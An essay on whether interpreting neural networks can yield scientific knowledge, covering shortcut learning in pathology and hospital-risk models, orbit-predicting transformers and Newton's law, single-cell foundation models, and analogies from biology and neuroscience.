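In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, calls the Alzheimer's result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire has an obvious interest in describing the result this way. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) makes a similar claim, that it reports the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model, in this case a model of single cells.

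"Major" seems premature for a result from 25 people, especially as the study itself describes the work as an early proof of concept. "Finding" is more defensible, because although cancer researchers already use the lengths of DNA fragments to look for tumours, Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied the idea to Alzheimer's. So Pleiades pointed to a possible link between the disease and something people already knew how to measure, rather than supplying a new concept, as AlphaZero may have done in chess.

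It is also unclear how much the researchers needed to look inside Pleiades to find this link. The final comparison used simple classifiers and ordinary measurements, so anyone with the same data could have run it without a foundation model. The model's internals gave the researchers a reason to try length, when the existing literature pointed to methylation. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", and it could be very valuable in a field with thousands of possible signals and money to test only a few. To measure its value, researchers could give one team the model's internals and another team only the data and the literature, then compare how many of each team's leads replicate in new patients.

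### A model that seemed to see mutations

A group at Brown University looked into a more impressive claim and found that it didn't hold up. Doctors diagnosing lung cancer often need to know which genetic mutation is driving it to choose a treatment. Pathologists can recognise cancer under a microscope, but they can't see the mutation and have to send the tissue for molecular analysis. Papers in *Nature* and *Nature Medicine* had reported that neural networks could identify mutations from images of the tissue alone. If so, the images contained visible signs of mutations that no person had noticed, and pathologists might have been able to learn from the networks what to look for.

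The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how Thomas Serre's group had to devise a test that only a superhuman model could pass but whose answers people could check. The group used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung cancer samples, then used molecular analysis to determine whether each cluster had a mutation in the KRAS gene, which is responsible for about 20% of lung cancers. The researchers trained a model on clusters whose mutation status they knew. They then showed it a slide with many clusters and compared its answer for each one with the molecular results.

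The model's predictions turned out to be guesses, and they were often wrong. On ordinary slides, however, it gave the right answer for the slide as a whole most of the time. The group found that it relied on visible signs of inflammation, which is weakly associated with the mutations but can have many causes unrelated to cancer.

Serre's group showed that a model can do well on whole slides without detecting mutations in cells. But it tested only one gene in one type of cancer, using a model it had trained itself, so published models of this kind may not all take the same shortcut. In 2021 the group used similar methods to show that a model did have superhuman vision, detecting dying cells faster and more accurately than people can.

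The group could identify the shortcut with confidence because it had molecular results for each cluster of cells, which gave it the correct answers at the level where the mutation occurs. The model's internals and its outputs on ordinary slides would not have been enough to settle the question. The Alzheimer's study has only a diagnosis for each person, so it resembles the original work on whole slides. A closer equivalent to the laser test would be to trace the unusually short fragments to particular cells and check whether those cells cut their DNA differently in people with Alzheimer's.

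## Does a network that predicts well contain the true explanation?

A network that predicts well does not necessarily contain the true explanation. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a network can often make them without representing the real cause. Researchers have found examples in simulated solar systems, human cells and hospital records, although they disagree about what the network in the best-known case had learned.

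### Shadows and flagpoles

If we know the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. The height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. Posner and colleagues use this old example from the philosophy of science to separate prediction from explanation. A network could learn to predict heights from shadows perfectly. Researchers who took it apart would find a correct formula, but they could not learn from it that the pole causes the shadow.

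This is why they object that interpretability explains the model and not the world. Researchers usually train a network first and try to explain it afterwards. The training rewards only prediction, so it doesn't push the network to organise what it learns around causes. Perfect interpretability tools would still recover a shortcut if that is what the network uses. Posner and colleagues conclude that developers should build models that have to learn in terms of simple mechanisms they can reuse across many situations. They doubt that larger predictive models will come to do this without being designed to, but they don't rule it out.

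### A network that predicted orbits

Their starkest evidence comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between a planet and the sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

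They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of each body at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on the masses and on the current positions and velocities. A network that bases its predictions on these quantities should easily learn other tasks that depend on them. Vafa and colleagues tested this by retraining copies of the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the same quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

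They also retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the law implied by its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems.

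| Sample | Recovered formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The search always returns some formula, so the ones in the table may be fits to bad predictions rather than laws the network applies. But if the network's predictions had followed an inverse-square law, the search should have found something close to it.

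Vafa and colleagues suspect that such networks learn only as much as they need for the next prediction. They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where they took a network trained on lists of moves and retrained it to reproduce the board. The retrained network often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones.

The simulated solar systems also made it easy to predict the planets' paths without calculating any forces. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny, so every planet followed an ellipse. A network could predict these paths perfectly by working out each ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it.

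### Did the test destroy the evidence?

In this experiment, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network, which changed its weights. Posner and colleagues describe the experiment as probing, but it didn't involve reading the network's activations. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the retraining erased physics the network had already learned.

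They repeated the experiment with the network's weights unchanged, training a linear probe to read the force from the activations. On 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network's. A probe trained on only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had already computed much of what the first probe needed. The retraining data contained stars of only one mass, and retraining weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

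Retraining can also make a network appear to have learned something it hadn't. Internò and colleagues tried both methods on networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of an exploding star. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the star's energy, but the correlation was 0.71 after retraining, presumably because retraining taught the network the answer.

Vafa's result is therefore weaker evidence of missing physics than it first appeared. But a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network uses Newton's law, since a probe can recover information that a network never uses. The formula recovered from the probe contains a $1/r^2$ term, but it adds this term to a leftover expression involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses.

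### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn either man's approach, depending on how many past positions it sees. They used a simpler simulation with one planet and a star of fixed mass. Over short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

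where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star.

Suppose the planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity's acceleration at that distance is also 1. It goes from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) next, but it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference of −0.040 in the first coordinate is the acceleration, −1, times $0.2^2$.

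A network given only the last two positions has to compute this bend from the planet's distance, which amounts to learning the force law. Liu and colleagues could read the force from such a network's activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 (1 is perfect), and the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When the network was given 100 positions, they could read the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9.

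The network with 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who kept only the most accurate network would therefore have kept Kepler's method and discarded Newton's, so better prediction does not always lead to better explanations.

Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew Newton's law. The restriction also wouldn't work unchanged on Vafa's data, where stars had different masses, because two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass.

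They found another likely problem with the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the codes gave only a rough map of space, which makes distances hard to calculate. Internò's probe worked best on a much later layer, where the network may have had a better map, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

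### Supplying the concept of force

A network with more of Newton's physics built in had already recovered the law of gravity from real observations. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies).

One part of their network takes the displacement between two bodies and produces an arrow that acts as a force. The arrows on the two bodies must be equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. To predict a body's acceleration, the network adds up all the arrows on it and divides the total by one adjustable number for that body. This number acts as the body's mass, because Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration. Training adjusts the masses and the force calculation together until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones.

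The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculates forces. Of more than 100 million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law. It predicted orbits better than the network it came from. When they replaced the learned force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

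So researchers can sometimes extract a true law from a network that predicts well. But Lemos and colleagues say they could do this only because they built in two of Newton's laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every direction. They also knew which part of the network to read. Posner and colleagues advise building explanatory structure into models and object to reading ordinary ones. This result supports their advice more than it answers their objection. In much of biology, nobody knows what equivalent structure to build in.

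### Genes that are active together

Some genes encode proteins called transcription factors, which help control other genes by turning them up or down. Biologists want to know which factor controls which genes. scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of single cells, seemed to offer a way to find out. When such a model processes one gene, its attention heads draw information from other genes, and researchers have treated strong attention between two genes as a sign that one controls the other.

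When Geneformer's attention links two genes, one may affect the other, but it is equally possible that they are just active together. If a factor turns on genes A and B, their activity will rise and fall together although neither affects the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked this against experiments that had turned down individual genes in human cells and recorded which other genes changed. Geneformer's attention picked out the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for a simple correlation between the genes' activity.

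Attention and correlation both did worse than a method that ignored the relationship between the genes. Ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies scored 0.881, presumably because variable genes are more likely to change after any disturbance. Adding attention to a few simple facts about each gene didn't improve the predictions, and removing the 50 attention heads that best matched known gene control didn't make them significantly worse. In another cell type, attention did clearly better than correlation, but the variability of individual genes was still a better predictor.

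Attention is only one part of a model, so *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looks for gene control elsewhere in the model. About half of the 82,525 features found in Geneformer matched something in biological databases, such as genes that work together in cell division. Switching off some of the well-matched features typically disturbed the model's predictions for the associated genes more than twice as much as its predictions for other genes. So the model uses these features, which correspond to real biology.

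But they revealed little about what controls genes. Of 48 transcription factors that the experiments had turned down, only 3 produced a response specific to the genes they are known to control. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised this only to 5, which suggests that the main limit was the model, not the autoencoder. The databases contain only a fraction of the true control relationships, so the tests may have missed some. Even so, the study distinguishes between what causes the model's output, which can be tested by switching off a feature, and what controls a gene, which can be learned only by changing the cell.

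### When asthma seemed to protect patients

A pattern can also mislead when it comes from how people behave. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk so the hospital could treat them at home. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the team also tried a method that produced readable rules. One rule recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

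The records did show that asthmatic patients did better, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Some made-up numbers show the problem. Suppose that with ordinary care, 15% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care lowers the figure for asthmatic patients to 5%. Then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual treatment}) = 0.05$$

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

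$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

which is at least 0.15. A network trained on the records would correctly predict 5%, and it would go on being right about new patients for as long as the hospital didn't act on its advice.

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case and wrote that if the rule-based system had learned this pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Caruana's own model for the task also predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, notes that the model's design let people remove this link before using the model.

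Doctors recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. If the rule had involved an obscure blood protein, they might have mistaken it for a discovery. This is a particular problem for machine-unique knowledge, because by definition people have no knowledge to check it against.

### Is opacity the real problem?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that our understanding is limited more by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models than by the model's opacity. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, for instance, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Without such evidence, a model whose calculations people could follow wouldn't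 help much.

The asthma case supports this argument. The rule was easy to read but misleading, and people recognized the problem through their knowledge of medicine and hospital policy.

The orbit case is less favourable to Sullivan's view. The evidence connecting the data to gravity is about as strong as it could be, because the researchers generated the orbits from Newton's laws. Yet three groups have studied the problem without settling what the original network learned, and they disagree about its internals. Sullivan could reply that the missing evidence is for a link between the network's calculations and gravity. That seems right, but opacity still matters because researchers can't gather that evidence without first knowing what the calculations are.

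The answer also depends on what someone wants to know. The network's success is enough to show that past positions can predict future ones. But to learn why planets move as they do, we would have to know how the network succeeds and have evidence that its method reflects the real cause. Even if researchers proved that the network fits ellipses, and so understood it completely, they would still need other observations to find out why the orbits are elliptical.

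### Testing what a network suggests

Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world. A hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is doubtful. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate genes affects a disease, and that researchers use a model's internals to pick a shortlist where 1 in 10 does. Testing only the shortlist would cut the average number of experiments per discovery from 100 to 10, even though 90% of the genes on it don't affect the disease. Researchers have to measure whether a real shortlist is that good, and Kendiukhov's results suggest that attention would add nothing to a shortlist based on simple facts about each gene.

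The right test depends on how the idea might be wrong. If it could be an accident of one training run, researchers can train other networks and check whether they learn it too. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) suggests that an explanation is more likely to reflect the cause of a disease when independent models agree on it. But agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same records. For example, every accurate model of the Pittsburgh patients should have linked asthma to a lower risk.

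Data collected in a different way are more useful. Data from a hospital that didn't send asthmatic patients to intensive care would probably have shown the opposite pattern. Blood samples from other clinics could show whether the Pleiades finding about Alzheimer's depends on how staff handled the original samples. But a successful replication isn't enough if both data sets share the same flaw, as they would if they came from two hospitals with the same policy.

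Experiments that change the supposed cause provide stronger evidence. Biologists can turn down a transcription factor and measure whether the predicted genes respond, and medical researchers can assign treatments at random. Some experiments would be unethical, such as sending asthmatic patients home to see how many die. Researchers can instead compare patients who happened to receive different care, but they must account for other differences between the groups.

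Astronomers can't move planets, but they can look for situations where rival explanations make different predictions. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same orbit for a single planet going around a star, but different orbits when a heavy neighbour pulls the planet off its ellipse. Vafa's simulations left out that pull.

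## How far does the comparison with biology and the human body hold?

Biologists study systems that work well although nobody designed them, so researchers who study neural networks often borrow from biology. The comparison explains fairly well why networks are hard to understand, but it is less useful for predicting how much people will eventually learn about them. Networks are far easier to experiment on than animals, but they may have less of the recurring structure that makes animals understandable.

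### Why a network is like an organism

Evolution keeps genetic changes that help an organism reproduce, and training adjusts weights to reduce a network's errors. Both are simple processes that can produce complicated results, and neither leaves behind a plan of the parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to introduce their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They liken features to cells, the building blocks that biologists could see only after the microscope was invented. But they warn against taking this too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

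Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight. Training also sets a network's connections directly, while evolution changes genes, which then guide the growth of a body. Evolution itself is not fully understood. Frank (2025) asks in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* how natural selection designs circuits by trial and error.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as they would an organism. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A map of the important pixels would highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond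 both to images of a thing and to its written name. This makes the mistake easy to explain, and similar mistakes with other labels easy to predict. Kästner and Crook accept that this research takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made explanation tool.

### Four humours

Thomas Dooms's *Neural networks and the human body* compares interpretability with medicine before modern science. The ancient Greeks believed health depended on a balance of four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Doctors bled patients to restore the balance, often doing more harm than good.

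Dooms, who works on interpretability and admits to knowing nothing about medicine, thinks that researchers have made similar mistakes with neural networks. Many have studied only surface behaviour, for example by finding tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier. Such experiments have helped protect models from attack but haven't explained why the changes work. Testing is often weak too, and Dooms admits to having judged many published graphs by whether they looked about right.

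Dooms also objects to relying on heatmaps, such as the saliency maps that Kim and colleagues tested. If a model is about to call a cat in a photograph a monkey because of its fur, a heatmap could still highlight the whole cat, and nobody could see the problem from it. Dooms prefers experiments that change something inside the network and measure the result.

The last difficulty is choosing the right scale. A body can be studied as limbs, organs, cells or atoms, and the membranes that separate many organs helped anatomists somewhat. In a network, layers are too coarse to explain much, and many single neurons respond to unrelated things, such as leaves and dice. Dooms hopes that mechanistic interpretability will find better units. Dooms also wants researchers to publish interactive displays and shared databases so that others can check more than a few hand-picked examples.

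The history of bloodletting supports Dooms's demand for better tests, but it also shows that learning how the body works inside is not enough to correct medical practice. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, yet doctors went on bleeding patients for more than two centuries. They got a direct reason to doubt the treatment in the 1830s, when the French doctor Pierre Louis compared the outcomes of pneumonia patients bled at different stages of the illness and found that bleeding did much less than doctors believed.

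### Could a biologist fix a radio?

Biologists can't easily tell whether their methods lead to a full understanding of a cell, because nobody has such an understanding to check their results against. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik therefore imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio, which engineers already understand. The radio has about a hundred components, roughly as many as a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

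Lazebnik's biologists get a grant to buy many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time or shoot the radios with metal particles to see which damage stops the music. One researcher finds a wire that is essential because it connects a long metal object to the rest of the radio, and names the object the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object, called the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The objects are presumably two aerials for different kinds of broadcast, but the biologists could not work this out from the terms they use.

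The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removing each part. With it, they can repair a radio with a visibly burnt component. It probably doesn't help if several adjustable components are out of tune, because those look normal and have the right connections. An engineer could fix that radio using a circuit diagram, which gives the value of every component and shows familiar modules, such as an amplifier. Lazebnik concludes that biology needs a similarly precise language.

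A neural network's weights and formulas already describe it precisely, but that solves only half of Lazebnik's problem. Researchers also need to recognise the working parts, as an engineer recognises an amplifier in a radio, and no textbook describes the modules that training produces.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple and Atari machines. They then treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

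First they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games, so a neuroscientist might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. For example, suppose one transistor is needed only to carry a 1 into the highest digit of a sum. Disabling it would stop a game that adds large numbers while starting up, but not a game that adds only small ones. The experiment would correctly show that the first game depends on the transistor, but not that the transistor is used for carrying.

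Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. Brightness and the transistors' activity probably both changed from one stage of a game to the next. A probe trained on a neural network can mislead researchers in the same way.

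A more modern method gave results that were true but not very informative. It rebuilt the activity of all the transistors from six underlying patterns, somewhat as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a dictionary of features. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Engineers, however, understand the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, adders belong to an arithmetic unit, and instructions from memory control that unit. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even with perfect data.

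Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive and recorded only the start of each game. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers often do something like this by training a network only to add, or by comparing how a network processes two sentences that differ in one name.

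They also note that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody could guess it. For example, someone who knows about binary addition can search the chip for an adder. But as with the arithmetic networks, this works only for concepts that people already have.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, has given biologists a test of how much they can learn from a wiring diagram of a nervous system. For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues cut worms into slices about 50 millionths of a millimetre thick, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced the nerve fibres through about 8,000 prints, mostly by hand. They found 302 neurons, which they grouped into 118 classes, and about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons, 600 electrical ones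 and 2,000 connections to muscles. The work took 15 years, according to Emmons (2015) in *The beginning of connectomics*.

The map explained some behaviour well. A worm moves forward if something touches its tail and backward if something touches its head. This is probably because touch neurons in the tail are wired to the circuit for forward movement, and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement. When researchers killed the touch neurons with a laser, the worm stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

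Other behaviours were harder to trace. Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that nearly four decades after the map appeared, biologists still knew little about what 26 of the 46 classes of interneurons do. Interneurons mostly pass signals between other neurons, so they have no obvious link to a sense organ or muscle that would indicate their function.

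Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. A simulation based on the wiring predicted these responses poorly. Its $R^2$ was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The predictions remained poor even when the researchers chose each connection's strength, and whether it excites or inhibits, to best fit the measurements.

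Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons they aren't directly connected to. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that their photographs couldn't show these signals. When Randi and colleagues tested mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of sending them, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, but still badly. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a draft map of part of this "wireless" system.

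Sceptics who argue that a complete parts list doesn't bring understanding have better evidence in the microprocessor than in the worm. The worm's list left out the wireless signals, and often the strength of a connection or whether it excites or inhibits. A neural network's weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and no signals travel outside them. Jonas and Kording also had a complete description of the microprocessor, and their methods still failed.

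### Better experiments, fewer landmarks

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a "strange science" because its measurements are exact and its experiments perfectly repeatable, yet its subject remains poorly understood. Researchers can copy a network, change one number in the copy, and run both versions on the same input, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Biologists cannot make such exact comparisons. In Randi's experiment, the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, and a signal that had excited the second neuron sometimes later inhibited it.

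But biologists can build on one another's work because individuals of a species are so alike. White and colleagues could combine several worms into one map because corresponding neurons had much the same positions and connections. Biologists still use the names the team gave those neurons. Similarly, a surgeon who has studied some human hearts knows roughly what to expect in the next patient.

Unlike the organs of two human bodies, the neurons of two networks trained from different random weights don't match up by position. Neuron 4,117 may respond to cars in one and to nothing recognisable in the other. Developers also replace their models often, so a detailed map of one may soon be out of date.

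More abstract descriptions may carry over better from one network to another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, although the parts that carried it out changed. They also report that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features but cover much the same region of the activation space. Even abstract descriptions don't always carry over, since the networks that learned modular addition sometimes used different methods. If networks have anything like organs, researchers may have to identify them by what they do rather than where they are.

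### Are evolved systems too tangled to understand?

John Wentworth's *Book Review* discusses Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, which changed his mind about whether humans can understand living things and deep neural networks. The review begins with a talk by a biologist who had used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit. An electrical engineer refused to analyse the circuit "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought living things had the same problem, since evolution connects parts by random mutation, and Wentworth used to agree.

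Some of Alon's evidence comes from the genes of the bacterium *E. coli*. Its transcription factors often control one another as well as other genes. Alon studied a network of 424 such elements with 519 connections, 40 of which lead from an element back to itself. If each connection led to a random element, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of doing this, so there would be only about 519/424, or 1.2, such loops.

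Another pattern, the feed-forward loop, occurs 42 times, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance. In one version, factor X switches on factor Y, and a gene becomes active only if both X and Y are present. If Y takes ten minutes to build up, a signal that activates X for five minutes has no effect on the gene, but one that lasts for half an hour does. The loop filters out brief signals, and anyone can understand it without knowing the rest of the cell. Alon found many of the same patterns in networks of neurons.

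These examples may make biology look easier to understand than it is. Textbooks describe the mechanisms that biologists have worked out, and maps of gene control contain only the connections they have found, which may leave out the most tangled ones. But explaining a system shows that it can be understood, while failing to explain it is much weaker evidence that it can't be, because someone may still work it out later.

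Recognising small patterns also doesn't explain a whole system. The worm's nervous system contains neat circuits like the one for touch, but most of its interneuron classes are still poorly understood. Emmons used an algorithm to divide the worm's neurons and muscles into ten groups that roughly match kinds of behaviour, such as searching for food and laying eggs. But many of the groups have no clear boundary between them, and a different algorithm would group the cells differently.

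In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), Wentworth considers why organisms should have separate parts at all, when simulated evolution usually produces a tangle. One answer comes from an experiment in which Nadav Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits became tangled. The researchers then alternated every 20 generations between two related goals:

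$$(x \ne y)\ \text{AND}\ (z \ne w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x \ne y)\ \text{OR}\ (z \ne w)$$

Now the circuits developed separate parts, and evolution reached good solutions much faster. When the goal changes, a circuit with one part for comparing $x$ with $y$ and another for comparing $z$ with $w$ has to change only its last step, while a tangled circuit may have to change almost everywhere. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied the same idea mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. The separate parts and the faster evolution both depend on each new goal sharing its sub-problems with the earlier ones.

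Wentworth sees signs in nature that changing goals made organisms modular. Animals that move to a new environment may need to eat different food but breathe the same air, so it helps to have a gut that can change without affecting the lungs. The ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, has done nearly the same job throughout evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. Wentworth has only qualitative examples like these as evidence.

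It isn't clear which case a neural network resembles. The scoring rule stays fixed during training, as in the experiment that produced tangled circuits. But a language model has to continue recipes and legal contracts in many languages, and these tasks share sub-problems such as grammar, which could favour separate parts. If so, a model trained on varied data should be easier to separate into parts than one trained on a narrow task. The evidence from small networks is mixed. ARC's 432-weight network and Nanda's arithmetic network each did one task, but only Nanda's had a regular structure.

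### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists first tried to explain the brain one cell at a time. They found neurons that respond to faces or to bars at a particular angle, and some proposed that single cells represent whole objects. Hu and colleagues describe how the field later turned to studying populations of neurons, because many cells together can carry information that is not clear from any single cell.

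Recordings from the part of monkeys' brains that controls movement are a well-known example. Each neuron there fires most when the arm moves in one preferred direction, but it also fires for other directions. Suppose that three neurons prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and that each fires at a rate of

$$10 + 10\cos(\text{direction of movement} - \text{preferred direction})$$

For a movement at 60 degrees, the rates are 15, 15 and 0. The first neuron would also fire at 15 for a movement at 300 degrees, so its rate alone isn't enough to tell the two movements apart. But if we draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate, the three arrows add up to one that points at exactly 60 degrees.

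Interpretability research has similarly moved from studying single neurons, such as the car detector, to studying features spread over many neurons. Single neurons still matter, however, because some of them, in both brains and networks, affect behaviour when researchers manipulate them.

In neuroscience, too, switching a part off can mislead researchers about what it does. If they suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird can't sing properly, which suggests that the region produces the song. But if they destroy the same region permanently, the bird's singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silence disrupts other circuits that normally receive signals from the region, and that those circuits can work without the signals once they have had time to adjust.

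Setting part of a neural network to zero is something like the sudden silencing. Later layers then receive numbers unlike any in training, so the network may fail at a task even if the missing part didn't perform it. The closest equivalent to the permanent injury would be to remove the part and train the network a little more. But recovery would be hard to interpret, because the network might have learned a new way to do the task.

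Combining several interventions can reveal more than any one of them. In mice that have to wait before making a movement, neurons in both halves of the brain show activity that predicts which movement will follow. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its planning activity was disrupted but quickly recovered, whereas after they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who had silenced only one half might have concluded that it was unnecessary.

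### What aspirin could do without an explanation

Medicine also shows how much people can do before they understand a mechanism. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. By then, doctors had learned from their patients what dose to give and that the drug could cause stomach bleeding. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate exactly how they cause unconsciousness. In the same way, people can test a neural network's answers and use it if they prove reliable, without knowing how it reaches them.

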